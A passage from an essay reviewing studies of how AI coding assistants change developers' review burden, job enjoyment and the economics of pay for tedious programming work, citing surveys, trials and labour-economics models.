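The extra work that assistants create for developers goes beyond code review. Developers direct the assistant before there is anything to review, and they evaluate its output while still writing the program. One study participant asked an assistant to track the width of an item on a web page and got a usable answer only after naming the technique it should use. Another said AI had increased the time spent asking whether code was correct, secure and maintainable, or made up. Prompting and checking also took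 up time in METR's first trial, where AI slowed developers down.

Vella and Blincoe propose the category for others to test. It is based on written answers that one researcher classified, and neither questionnaire covered how many hours people spent supervising. The study shows that this work exists and that the six standard tasks do not capture it well, but it cannot show how much of the time saved went to supervision.

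Vella and Blincoe also found what they call a "productivity-experience paradox". At both dates, 84% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. Over the same six months, the share of matched participants who said AI had worsened their mental effort, their concentration or the speed of the feedback they got rose from 14% to 27%. Concentration was the most common complaint. On average, people still rated AI's effect on all three as positive, and the rating for feedback improved significantly. The true share of people who had a worse experience may be higher, because the study excluded those who had given up on the tools.

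Psychologists described a similar problem in factories and control rooms long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. People do this badly, because attention drifts when little goes wrong and skills fade without practice. Vella and Blincoe quote Bainbridge, who called such a job "very boring but very responsible". They also cite Endsley and Kiris, who found that operators who had watched a problem instead of working on it were slower to take over when an automated decision aid failed. The aid also had not reduced the workload the operators reported.

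Vella and Blincoe distinguish their participants' work from that of Bainbridge's operator, because an engineer using an assistant decides prompt by prompt what to hand over and so stays active. That was a fair description of the predictive text and chat tools of early 2025. But an agent that runs alone for 20 minutes and usually succeeds leaves its user much closer to the operator's position, looking for a rare mistake in work that seems fine.

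### Reviewers at a large company

Reviewers report that such mistakes have become more common. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. They asked some respondents to compare reviewing now with reviewing before colleagues used AI to write code. In each row of the table, the remaining respondents saw no change.

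| Experience | More common or worse | Less common or better |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Changes that were too large | 60% | 13% |
| Authors who could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Code that was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| Descriptions that lacked the necessary context | 20% | 47% |

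The last row shows an improvement, probably because assistants write the descriptions. Reviewers saw no clear difference in how often changes lacked evidence of testing or broke the project's conventions.

In the interviews, reviewers described taking over work that code authors used to do. One had tried and failed to coach another developer's AI through review comments, and said this left "zero responsibility on the authors". Another recalled an AI-written repair that fixed the intended problem but would have changed how nearly everyone saw their email, which the team noticed only after accepting the repair.

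The median respondent to Newman and colleagues' survey spent six to ten hours a week reviewing code. In Kumar and colleagues' 2024 survey at Microsoft, code review took about 5% of the week, or two hours. Much of that difference comes from who answered, because Newman and colleagues invited only people who had recently commented on code.

Developers can do more code review without doing more tedious work. Most Microsoft developers identified with code review in 2025, and 71% of Newman and colleagues' respondents said their reviewing had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Some interviewees credited AI with catching small faults first. To that extent, the claim that AI takes over the tedious work holds within code review. But 56% also said they put more effort into verifying that a change addressed the right problem. One reviewer often asked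 whether the author had meant to include something, and the answer was often no. Such questions concern intent, but they are a chore for the reviewer, and the author could have prevented them by reading the code.

### Open-source maintainers

A company can pay people to review code, but many open-source projects rely on volunteers. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), Xu, Medappa and colleagues studied Microsoft-owned projects from July 2020 to July 2022. Like Yeverechyahu and colleagues, they compared projects in languages that early Copilot supported (1,660) with projects in other languages (1,095), before and after Copilot's first preview in June 2021.

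Projects in supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests. For a given number of pull requests, authors also had to make 2.4% more revisions after submitting. Among 1,699 individual contributors, grouped by how active they had been before Copilot, the least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. The most active quarter, the core developers, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits.

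Xu and colleagues conclude that reviewing pulled experienced developers away from writing code, but their figures suggest that reviewing is unlikely to explain the whole drop in commits. Core developers had each reviewed about 166 pull requests a year, and that number rose by only about ten, while their commits fell by about 164 a year. For reviewing to explain the whole drop, each extra review would have had to displace about 16 commits. Core developers also submitted only about nine fewer pull requests a year, from an initial 160, so some may simply have saved their work in fewer, larger commits. The researchers could not see who used Copilot. The rise in reviewing is a modest but direct sign of extra maintenance work, while the fall in writing probably has other causes too.

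*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) used better data on Copilot use to study how long projects took to integrate code. GitHub supplied the share of each project's contributors who used Copilot each month in 2021 and 2022. The study compared 4,491 projects that used Copilot with 3,146 that did not, weighting the second group so that its earlier record matched the first group's.

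Projects that used Copilot accepted 5.9% more pull requests, but the average time from submission to acceptance rose by 8%. A longer wait does not in itself mean more tedious work, but accepted pull requests also drew 6.5% more comments each, and core developers completed more reviews. The extra discussion may have been worthwhile, since it covered a wider range of topics. The number of reported bugs per accepted pull request did not change significantly. Despite the longer average wait, projects accepted 4.1% more pull requests within three days of submission.

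Song and colleagues found that core developers' share of accepted pull requests rose, while Xu and colleagues found that core developers wrote less. The conflict may arise partly because one study counted pull requests and the other counted commits. Both studies found that core developers reviewed more. Code from occasional contributors also became slower to integrate relative to the project's average, which Song and colleagues attribute to those contributors' weaker knowledge of the project.

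Hoffmann and colleagues found that maintainers with free Copilot did less project management, which seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' results. But Hoffmann's team followed individual maintainers, while Song's looked at whole projects. A maintainer's own assistant may remove some chores while other people's assistants add to the queue.

All three studies describe early Copilot, and the pressure on maintainers seems to have grown since. In January 2026 the maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after a flood of AI-generated reports took up their time and revealed little of use. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 294 projects in which the proportion of one-time contributors' pull requests that maintainers accepted was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. They also cite a count of AI policies among the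 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of the 118 projects with a policy, most allowed AI-assisted contributions, but 74% required a person to be involved, which leaves part of the checking to contributors.

### Can AI do the checking too?

If people are slow at checking code, AI could do it instead. Some companies already rely on AI review. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". If this works, the new tedious work of checking code will last only until review tools are good enough to take it over.

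GitHub's AI reviewer, launched in February 2025, reads pull requests and comments on possible faults, but a person still decides whether to accept each change. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), Xu, Medappa and Tunc compared 689 maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who did not, in Python projects from March 2024 to February 2026.

Maintainers with the AI reviewer went on to review 10% more pull requests and handle 14% more comments on each. Contributors sent more code at first, perhaps because they expected quick feedback. The surge from human contributors faded after about a month, and their numbers later fell below those of the comparison group. Automated accounts kept sending more. At any given moment, an open pull request from a person was 4.2% more likely to be accepted if the AI had reviewed it, while one from an automated account was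 21.5% less likely.

Xu, Medappa and Tunc conclude that the AI reviewer speeds up reviewing but adds to the maintenance burden. The added burden may be smaller than this suggests, because people's pull requests also shrank, with about 14% fewer added lines and 34% fewer changed files. If maintainers received 8% more pull requests, each 14% shorter, they had roughly 7% less human-written code to read. They had more pull requests and conversations to follow, but perhaps no more code. Maintainers may also have turned to the AI reviewer because their projects were getting busier, in which case it did not cause all of the increase.

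The result for automated accounts is weak evidence about coding agents. Most of these accounts were older bots that follow fixed rules to do things like update the other software a project relies on. Agents sent only 1.7% of the pull requests.

Newman and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey inside a company. Of their respondents, 82% had used AI for reviewing, and most of those asked said it made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet AI users had no less difficulty keeping up with reviews than non-users, and slightly more by one measure, probably because those with the longest queues had the most reason to try it. AI review also created its own checking work. Just over half said the AI's comments missed important problems at least half the time, and a similar share found them too long or complex that often. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites earlier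 studies in which AI reviewers reduced manual effort but sometimes added comments without shortening the wait.

AI can make each review quicker without shrinking the review queue. Better tools could shrink it if they let people skip some reviews, but where a named person is responsible for each change, that person still has a reason to review it.

In Newman and colleagues' survey, reviewers said the new team practice that had helped most was a rule that authors review their own code changes, by hand or with AI, before asking anyone else to.

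### Who gains from one change

An agent can save a developer time but add work for the reviewer. In a hypothetical example, a developer spends 20 minutes prompting an agent and correcting its work on a change that would have taken an hour longer to write by hand. A colleague then spends 25 minutes more on the review than a handwritten version would have needed.

| | Author | Colleague | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
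| Writing | 60 minutes saved | | 60 minutes saved |
| Prompting and correcting | 20 minutes spent | | 20 minutes spent |
| Extra review | | 25 minutes spent | 25 minutes spent |
| Result | 40 minutes gained | 25 minutes lost | 15 minutes gained |

If asked how much time AI saves, the author would truthfully say 40 minutes, but the team gained only 15 because the reviewer spent an extra 25. If the project requires two reviewers and each spends an extra 25 minutes, the team loses ten minutes, while the author still saves 40. With one reviewer, four such changes in a day save the author 2 hours and 40 minutes and add 1 hour and 40 minutes to the reviewer's work.

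Suppose the author instead spends ten minutes checking the change before sending it, which cuts the colleague's extra time from 25 minutes to ten. The author then gains 30 minutes, the colleague loses ten and the team gains 20.

The effect on tedium depends on how interesting the code would have been to write. If it was boilerplate, the author replaced an hour of dull work with 20 minutes of supervision, and the colleague took on some of the tedium. If it was a feature the author would have enjoyed building, an hour of interesting work was replaced by 45 minutes of directing, correcting and reviewing, split between the two of them.

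## Do developers enjoy the work that is left?

If AI assistants leave developers the interesting problems, developers should enjoy their work more. The best-known evidence for this comes from GitHub, which sells Copilot. In 2022 the company surveyed more than 2,000 programmers, mostly professionals and students, and between 60% and 75% reported feeling more fulfilled, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. All of them had been using Copilot over the previous year, so the survey missed people who had tried it and given up. It also had no comparison group, so it could not separate Copilot's effect from other changes in their working lives.

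### A randomised trial of Copilot

*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger design. The team, which included Microsoft researchers, invited 10,000 randomly chosen engineers at a large software company to join a three-week trial. Volunteers first rated their agreement with statements about AI tools, their own skills and their jobs. The researchers then randomly assigned those with little or no Copilot experience either to receive it or to avoid AI coding tools. Everyone kept a short daily diary and answered the same questions again at the end. Of 228 eligible volunteers, 106 finished and followed their instructions: 35 with new access to Copilot, 29 without it, and 42 who had already been using it.

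Among those who received Copilot, average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61 out of 5, and the average rating of the tools' usefulness rose from 2.93 to 3.51. But they did not trust the tools significantly more, and their feelings about their work did not change significantly. Asked in an open question whether AI had affected how they felt about work, 66% described some change. Some had become more enthusiastic, and others more aware that they needed to keep up with the technology.

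The trial shows that people enjoyed the tool, but not that they enjoyed the job more. A modest improvement in the job would have been hard to detect, because the groups were small and the volunteers were already fairly contented. Before the trial, they rated their fulfilment at work 3.98 out of 5, and 94% believed their work mattered. The trial also lasted only three weeks, and some participants hardly coded during it because of meetings, planning or holidays.

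Developers with Copilot became more confident that they had a unique set of technical skills, but so did developers without it, by almost exactly the same amount, so the increase can't be attributed to Copilot. Butler and colleagues suspect that constant news about AI had made both groups think about what AI could not do.

The diaries give some support to the narrowest version of the claim, that AI can make a dull task pleasant. One participant was shocked at how well Copilot wrote documentation and promised to "happily write docs like this forever". Documentation was the task Microsoft's developers identified with least in 2025.

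### A sense of loss

Interviews from 2026 describe developers who are much less happy. For *Out of Place in My Own Work* (2026), Russo interviewed 21 software engineers in different roles and organisations. Russo uses the term "AI-induced displacement" for the ways in which AI tools unsettle engineers' sense of craft, identity and belonging, and divides it into six dimensions:

- how engineers justify and adopt solutions that AI produced
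- changes in their professional identity
- conflicts with their ethical and professional standards
- interruptions to concentration
- changes in how teams work together and recognise each other's contributions
- a loss of meaning in the work, and doubts about whether they can keep doing it in the long term

Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, studied one large Danish software company, which they call SoftHouse, a year after it began promoting AI. The company appointed "AI ambassadors" and assessed staff on a five-level scale of AI maturity, with level 5 meaning that agents do the work. The researchers interviewed 21 people and identified five negative psychological effects: distress at not knowing which skills would keep their value, anxiety about being accountable for the AI's work, a heavier mental load,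 disruption to professional identity, and a loss of meaning and satisfaction. The table shows how many people in each role described the last three.

| Role | Loss of meaning and satisfaction | Disrupted identity | Heavier mental load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers (10) | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Architects (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Testers (3) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Senior managers (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One engineer told Alami and colleagues that "being a software engineer who writes code is sort of who I was". Another had taken pride in using keyboard shortcuts well and navigating large programs quickly, but felt these skills no longer mattered much. Both engineers had enjoyed parts of the work that an outsider might consider mechanical.

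Interviews can show that a feeling exists, what forms it takes and what people think caused it, but they are poor at showing how common it is. If only one developer in ten felt a sense of loss, researchers who interviewed 21 randomly chosen developers would still have an 89% chance of meeting at least one who did, and that person's remarks could fill a page of the results.

The result for SoftHouse's engineers is more striking, because all ten described a loss of meaning. But even if they had been a random sample of all developers, the result would be compatible with a true figure as low as about 74%, and they were not a random sample, because they all worked for one company that was pressing staff to use AI. Alami and colleagues also counted anyone who mentioned a cost at least once, so someone who made a passing remark counts as much as someone who spoke of little else. They set out to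 study costs, and did not count how many of the ten also described new pleasures. They found little evidence that people opposed the adoption of AI.

Experiments are better at establishing causes. In one cited by Russo, Wu, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found that working with generative AI improved people's performance on a task but undermined their interest in doing a task for its own sake (intrinsic motivation). If that holds for programmers, they could lose some pleasure even in the tasks they still do themselves.

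### Easy tasks were also a rest

Developers who give up easy tasks may also lose the breaks those tasks provided. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) reports a survey of people across the technology industry, including product managers, designers and founders as well as developers. One respondent expected AI to leave people only creative and strategic work, and thought eight hours a day of it was unrealistic: "I used to take rest during repetitive tasks."

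A developer might spend three hours of an eight-hour day on difficult decisions and five on easier work. If an assistant halves the time the easier work takes, and the developer spends the 2.5 hours saved on difficult decisions too, the day is still eight hours long but includes 5.5 hours of difficult decisions. This would count as a success under the claim that assistants free developers for interesting problems, but the developer may go home exhausted.

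Some evidence fits this account. Seven of the ten engineers at SoftHouse described a heavier mental load, and concentration was the most common complaint behind the "productivity-experience paradox" that Vella and Blincoe reported. But checking AI's work could have caused both problems, even if easy tasks had never provided any rest.

Much tedious work was not restful. Most of the Microsoft developers who rated documentation, customer support and setting up environments in 2025 found them demanding. Developers may lose a break when an assistant takes over boilerplate or simple renaming, but probably not when it spares them an afternoon of installation errors. None of these studies measured how tired developers were as the share of easy work in their day fell, so this explanation is plausible but largely untested.

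### Making things and approving them

Developers can get little satisfaction from an assistant's code even when it works. One engineer at SoftHouse said that the finished product "feels like something I didn't make anymore". Mali and colleagues relate such feelings to the theory of psychological ownership, which holds that people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, getting to know it closely and putting themselves into it. A developer who asks an agent for a function and reads the result has less control over the details, knows the code less well and has put less into it than one who writes the function by hand.

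In a survey by Mali and colleagues, the 48 respondents reported less deep focus and less control over code and design when programming with AI than without it. They also reported talking less with colleagues about technical problems and switching tasks more often. Their ratings for writing, refactoring and fixing code differed only slightly. The differences were generally larger among the 34 people with at least five years' experience, who had learned to program before AI tools were common. Some of them may remember programming by hand as more enjoyable than it was. In DORA's 2024 survey, by contrast, people who used AI more spent more time absorbed in their work. That survey covered older tools, and both surveys relied on self-reports.

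The differences between roles at SoftHouse also fit this explanation. Testers already judged other people's work for a living, and one said of using AI, "I really like working with it". Architects decide how a system should fit together but often depend on developers to build it. One was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" for building prototypes, but also complained that AI was "taking away all the fun parts" and had turned the job into that of a "prompt monkey". With only three testers and three architects, the pattern is worth investigating but is weak evidence.

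If this explanation is right, AI will please people who previously couldn't make what they had in mind, and disappoint people who enjoyed the work that AI has taken over. A product manager, whose job is to decide what a product should do, told Segal and Rachitsky that "Product has become fun again!" and described long hours of excited exploration. Similarly, developers told Microsoft's researchers in 2026 that they could now build parts of a product outside their own speciality. For the master's thesis *Developer Productivity in the Age of Generative AI*, Appiah (2026) interviewed 12 senior engineers, who described moving from "coder to conductor". AI gave them more autonomy, but they worried about losing their skills.

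Programmers may not be the only people who face this problem. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) compared how exposed tasks in many occupations were to AI with what workers found meaningful in them. Workers associated the most exposed tasks with creativity, personal agency and positive emotions, and the less exposed tasks with relationships and meeting people in person. This is awkward for programmers, since the Microsoft developers identified less with communicating with stakeholders than with almost anything else. But exposure is an estimate of what AI could do, so the study doesn't show that workers have given up these tasks.

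Developers have found several ways to cope. Some staff at SoftHouse redefined their job, and one distinguished "delivering software" from "delivering code". An engineer began each day by coding by hand to maintain the skill. Others had stopped looking for enjoyment in programming at work and found it in their free time.

### Expectations rise with output

Even developers who enjoy each task may not enjoy having more of them. Ye and Ranganathan, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied a 200-person American technology company for eight months. They reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026 that employees using AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Ye regularly observed people at work and conducted more than 40 interviews.

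In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye described three ways work had intensified. People took on tasks that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts to AI during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, times when they used to pause. They also worked on several tasks at once, and some ran multiple agents while reviewing code or sitting in meetings.

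Ye argues that these changes can reinforce themselves. People produce more because they are excited about what they can do, and managers and colleagues gradually come to see the extra output as normal. Everyone then has to work at the new pace, including people who were never excited. An engineer at SoftHouse described the beginning of this process: "you can do more, so you feel like you need to do more". *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a preliminary study of software professionals, also reports pressure to work faster, along with extra checking and frustration.

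Ye was most surprised by the contrast between how people felt while using AI and how they felt about their work overall. While they were prompting and experimenting, they spoke of momentum and new abilities. When they looked back on their work more broadly, some described feeling busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. This could explain why studies of AI and enjoyment disagree, since a developer may truthfully give a glowing report of an afternoon with an agent and a much gloomier one of the year.

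Ye and Ranganathan studied one company, had no similar company without AI to compare it with, and observed other staff as well as developers. They wrote about the research while it was still in progress. But people elsewhere have the same fear. In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, 51% of respondents worried about having to do more for the same pay and 46% about becoming trapped in an unsustainable pace. Only 22% worried about losing their job to AI.

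Ye recommends that companies build in pauses before important decisions, deliver AI's less urgent results in batches, and protect time for concentration and for talking to colleagues. The researchers had not tested these proposals.

### How many people enjoy it more

Large surveys give a better idea of the balance between delight and grief, although none included a direct question about it. Segal and Rachitsky came closest by asking respondents how working with AI had changed their view of themselves as professionals.

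| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Amplified: able to do more, and better | 49.0% |
| Redefined: the role is changing, for neither better nor worse | 27.4% |
| Destabilised: less sure where they stand or what is really theirs | 13.9% |
| Diminished: less essential or less valuable | 5.0% |
| Unchanged | 3.2% |

More than twice as many people felt amplified as felt destabilised or diminished. These categories aren't clear-cut, since 77% of respondents chose at least one positive and one negative emotion to describe how they felt about AI. One wrote of feeling "amplified and destabilized at the same time".

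Respondents to the same survey still seem to enjoy the work itself. Of them, 42.6% enjoyed their work very much or extremely, 36.7% moderately, and 20.6% slightly or not at all. Segal and Rachitsky say that enjoyment was holding up even though the share with significant burnout had risen from 44.7% to 55.7% in a year. They think enjoyment depends on the work itself and burnout on the amount. If they are right, AI could give developers so many interesting problems that they end up worse off.

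Stack Overflow's 2026 survey covers more developers but reports on AI and job satisfaction separately. Of 14,428 people who answered a question about AI tools, 62% viewed them favourably and 21.5% unfavourably (Stack Overflow, 2026). In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), Stack Overflow reports that 71% of people who used AI every day had a positive view of it, though people who like a tool are also more likely to use it daily. Asked how work was going, 22% of 18,876 respondents were happy, 45% described themselves as complacent and 33% were not happy. Stack Overflow says that fewer people were happy, and more were unhappy, than the year before.

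Many developers evidently like AI tools without being happy at work. Participants in the much smaller trial by Butler and colleagues were mostly content with their jobs, but their feelings about work also did not change significantly as they came to like the tools more. AI may not be the cause of the unhappiness. Stack Overflow mentions layoffs and months-long job searches, which also affect how people answer a general question about work.

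In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, founders enjoyed their work the most, which the researchers think is because they control their own work. However, the survey left out founders whose companies had failed, and 47% of the founders it included were at least moderately burned out. People at small companies were less likely to feel destabilised by AI (15% at companies of up to ten people, compared with 23% at companies of more than 10,000).

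## Do employers pay for the tedious part?

Even if AI assistants did all the dull work, developers would be left with the interesting problems only if employers kept paying people to work on them. One participant in the Hacker News thread doubted that they would, arguing that companies pay programmers for tedious work because it is tedious. This could mean that companies mostly need ordinary software, so there are too few interesting problems to fill everyone's week. It could also mean that part of a programmer's salary makes up for the dullness and would shrink along with it, or that the dull tasks are the reason the job exists.

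If AI assistants took over the tedious work, a shortage of interesting problems would leave developers with hours their employers had no use for. If salaries include extra pay for dull work, developers would keep their jobs but earn less. Jobs that consist of dull tasks would disappear.

### Too few interesting problems

Patrick McKenzie's *Don't Call Yourself a Programmer* (2011), an essay of career advice for young engineers on his blog Kalzumeus, puts 90% of programming jobs in "line of business" software, the programs that companies run for their own operations. These track expenses, price insurance policies and flag suspicious orders for the fraud department. A form for reporting travel expenses might save a company with 2,000 employees 5,000 hours a year, worth $250,000 at $50 an hour, however boring the form was to write.

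McKenzie gives no source for the 90%, but others in the industry described it the same way. The software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky, in *Talk at Yale* (2007), told students that most programmers wrote in-house software. His example was a maker of aluminium cans that needs a program nobody sells. He warned them against such jobs, partly because they were not fulfilling.

Paul Graham, who later co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, explained the shortage of interesting paid work by supply and demand in *Hackers and Painters* (2003). Customers want their mundane problems solved, so connecting a company's old database to its web server pays better than designing a programming language. He advised programmers to take a day job and write beautiful software on the side. That is a sensible plan for one programmer, but it assumes that employers won't pay for much of the interesting work.

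In *do call yourself a programmer and other career advice*, a reply to McKenzie, yosefk treats in-house work as a choice. Many working programmers are not very skilled, yosefk argues, so a good one can probably get a job in whichever 10 to 20% of the industry they prefer. But if only one job in ten is interesting, nine programmers in ten will have to take other jobs, however skilled they become.

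Ordinary software also involves some interesting work, because somebody has to decide what the program should do. For example, a project might need 6 hours of interesting design and 34 hours of dull work, a full 40-hour week. An assistant that makes the dull work four times as fast would cut it to 8.5 hours.

| Hours per week | Before AI | With AI, same number of projects | With AI, as many projects as fit |
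|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Interesting work | 6 | 6 | 16.6 |
| Dull work | 34 | 8.5 | 23.4 |
| Nothing to do | 0 | 25.5 | 0 |

The developer gets more interesting work only if the employer wants nearly three times as many projects. Something like this has happened before. O'Reilly points out that when software became easier to create, its price fell and developers could build things that more people were willing to pay for. But most of the new projects would probably be ordinary, and a third expense form is less interesting to design than the first. So a developer with free time can still run out of interesting work, because the employer decides what is worth building.

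### Extra pay for dull work

In a well-known essay from April 2005, Graham also argues that unpleasant work pays, quoting the Yorkshire saying "where there's muck, there's brass". Graham thinks the reverse is true as well, and that people enjoy developing programming languages so much that the work pays nothing at all. Similarly, the programmer apenwarr wrote in the blog post *When there's only one* (2006) that banking software was among the easiest to write, yet paid well for reasonable hours, while video game developers accepted terrible conditions for the sake of the work.

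Economists call this extra pay a compensating wage differential. A job must offer it when the same people could take more pleasant work. The idea goes back to Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). In the chapter *Of Wages and Profit in the different Employments of Labour and Stock*, Smith observed that a blacksmith seldom earned as much in twelve hours as a coal miner did in eight, because the miner's work was dirtier, more dangerous and underground. He also argued that hunters and fishermen were poor because other people did the same things for fun.

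Smith also explained the size of the difference. If coal-heavers earned more than enough to make up for their conditions, other workers would crowd into the trade until pay fell. If they earned too little, presumably some would leave and pay would rise. Pay settles where the two jobs are equally attractive.

Smith listed four other things that affect wages: the cost of learning the trade, how steady the work is, how much trust it requires and the chance of succeeding at it. Programming takes a long time to learn and often requires trust, so a high salary alone is not evidence that employers are paying extra for tedious work.

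In the 1970s and 1980s the American economist Sherwin Rosen turned Smith's idea into a mathematical model, which Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, counts among the cornerstones of labour economics. Rosen allowed for the fact that people mind the same conditions to different degrees. Let c be the extra yearly pay a developer would need to accept a dull job instead of an interesting one. The developer takes the dull job if

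dull salary − interesting salary > c.

The extra pay a person needs to accept dull work, c, may be close to zero for someone who likes routine and very large for someone who hates it. Employers with dull jobs have to raise the salary until enough people accept, so the extra pay matches the c of the last person they need to hire. Everyone else in a dull job minds it less and earns more than they would have settled for. Employers who can make the work pleasant for less than the extra pay do that instead, and an AI assistant may be a cheap way to do it.

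Suppose a dull programming job pays $130,000, an interesting one pays $115,000, and the last person hired for the dull job finds the two equally attractive. The employer is then paying $15,000 a year for the tedium. If AI removes the tedium and nothing else changes, the formerly dull job becomes as pleasant as the interesting one but still pays $15,000 more. Developers leave the interesting job to apply for it, so its employer can fill posts for less, and its salary falls toward $115,000. The other employer may have to raise pay a little to keep staff, so the salaries could meet somewhere in between.

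The table assumes that they meet at $115,000. A job's worth to each developer is its salary minus what the tedium costs them.

| What the tedium costs the developer | Best job before AI | Best job after AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 a year | Dull, worth $125,000 | Either, worth $115,000 | −$10,000 |
| $15,000 a year | Either, worth $115,000 | Either, worth $115,000 | None |
| $25,000 a year | Interesting, worth $115,000 | Either, worth $115,000 | None |

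Developers who hated the tedium were never in the dull job, so they have no extra pay to lose. Those who found the two jobs equally attractive lose $15,000, but they also lose the tedium it made up for. Those who hardly minded the tedium lose the most, because the extra pay was mostly a gain for them. Dash divides coders into a larger group who chose programming as a stable, well-paid career and a smaller one who see it as part of who they are. Neither group is defined by how much it minds dull work, but if the career-minded mind it less, they have more to lose from this change.

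Companies rarely cut salaries, so the fall in pay would probably come through lower starting pay and smaller rises. But if developers find checking an agent's output as dull as writing boilerplate, employers would still have to pay the extra $15,000.

### What people give up for work they like

The best-known measurement comes from *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999), which examines whether biologists accept lower pay from employers that let them publish their results and follow their own research agenda. Any trade-off between pay and freedom is hard to see because better scientists get better offers of every kind, so a star may have more of both than an average colleague.

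Stern's solution was to compare job offers made to the same person. Between June 1998 and June 1999, he surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs, most of them finishing postdoctoral posts. The main sample had 66 people with 166 job offers between them. For each offer, they reported the salary, whether they could publish, how strongly the employer encouraged publishing, and whether they could continue their existing research.

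Stern found that employers that allowed publishing offered the same person roughly 25% less than other employers did. The average salary offer was a little over $60,000, so the scientists were giving up about $15,000 a year. This gap did not show up when Stern compared all the offers without regard to who had received them. Offers that let people continue their own projects also came with lower salaries, but part of that difference reflected the type of employer, such as a university or an established firm, and the rest was not statistically significant.

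The 25% estimate depends on perhaps a dozen offers that did not allow publishing, since more than nine in ten did. When Stern left out academic jobs, the discount was somewhat smaller and only marginally significant. The freedom to publish also differs from relief from dull work because it brings recognition from other scientists. Still, Stern's results show that skilled people will sometimes give up a lot of money for a kind of work they value, and that a simple comparison of salaries can miss this completely.

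Programmers show a similar preference. In an experiment reported by Black (2022), Joy Buchanan, an economist at Samford University, offered a short programming job to a group of mostly college students. Most would do it if the pay was high enough. *Willingness to Be Paid*, a summary from the American research centre CGO, reports that enjoyment was the most important factor in the decision, and that people willing to work for less reported enjoying programming more. Gender and previous training made little or no difference. This supports the workers' side of the theory, but a one-off task for students cannot show what companies pay experienced developers.

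*Paying to Program?* (Tambe, Ye and Cappelli, 2019) comes closest to measuring that. It uses records from a large American job board where more than 50,000 IT workers listed their current pay, the technologies they used and the salary they wanted from their next job. Employers could see the requested salary, so job seekers who asked for too much could lose offers. Workers who used newer technologies asked for about 2 to 4% more to leave than similar workers who did not. The figure was about 5% at employers that encouraged staff to develop skills.

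Employee reviews on Glassdoor fitted the same pattern. Staff valued employers with old, unpopular systems mostly for the pay. People who would give up money for newer technology seem to have treated their job partly as training for the next one, and interest in the work does not seem to be their main reason. The effect was stronger among younger workers and in places where many other employers wanted the same skills, and people who used the newer systems changed jobs sooner.

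These figures are also much smaller than the difference in the invented example, where $15,000 is 13% of the interesting job's salary. A difference of 2 to 5% would be $2,300 to $5,750. A job can be dull for many reasons besides old technology, so the total extra pay for tedium may be higher, but nothing in the data on IT workers suggests that it is a large part of their pay.

### Scarce skill and higher output

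Employers have other reasons to pay programmers well. McKenzie, who described most business software as boring, also says that companies hire engineers only to raise revenue or cut costs. The expense form saves $250,000 a year, so that is the most the company would sensibly pay for a year's use of it. The programmer's share depends on how hard it is to find someone else who could write the form.

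Work is often both difficult and unpleasant, which makes it hard to tell which quality the employer is paying for. *Where there's muck, there's brass* (2007) quotes Spolsky's remark that the market pays for solutions to "gnarly problems", not easy ones. By "gnarly" Spolsky meant work that makes you unhappy, but he contrasted it with work that anyone could do. His example of what doesn't pay is a simple website with no barriers to entry.

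*"Code was never the hard part" is an insult to all programmers* uses pay to argue that writing code was the scarce skill. It argues that if deciding what to build were harder, product managers would earn more than developers and face equally rigorous interviews. It gives no salary figures. Even if the argument is right, developers' salaries could fall, because AI assistants now supply much of that skill. This could happen even if employers never paid developers for tedium itself.

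Plenty of dull work earns very little. Cleaning offices is tedious and tiring, but employers don't need to pay much because many people can do it and many of them have few better options. Any extra pay for dullness is relative to what the same person could earn in other jobs. Smith also noted that common soldiers earned less than labourers despite enduring far more, because young men overrated their chances of glory. If AI lets almost anyone check simple programs, that work could be both dull and badly paid. Dash expects companies to move in this direction by having staff in lower-paid product roles delegate coding to AI.

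More hopefully, AI can raise the value of what each developer produces, and some of the gain may go into wages. Stern found the same two effects among biologists. They would accept less pay in order to publish, but publishing could also make a company's research more productive, and the company might share the benefit with its staff. The 25% discount was the net result of both effects.

The change in a developer's salary can be written the same way:

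change in salary = (developer's share × rise in the value of output) − lost extra pay for tedium.

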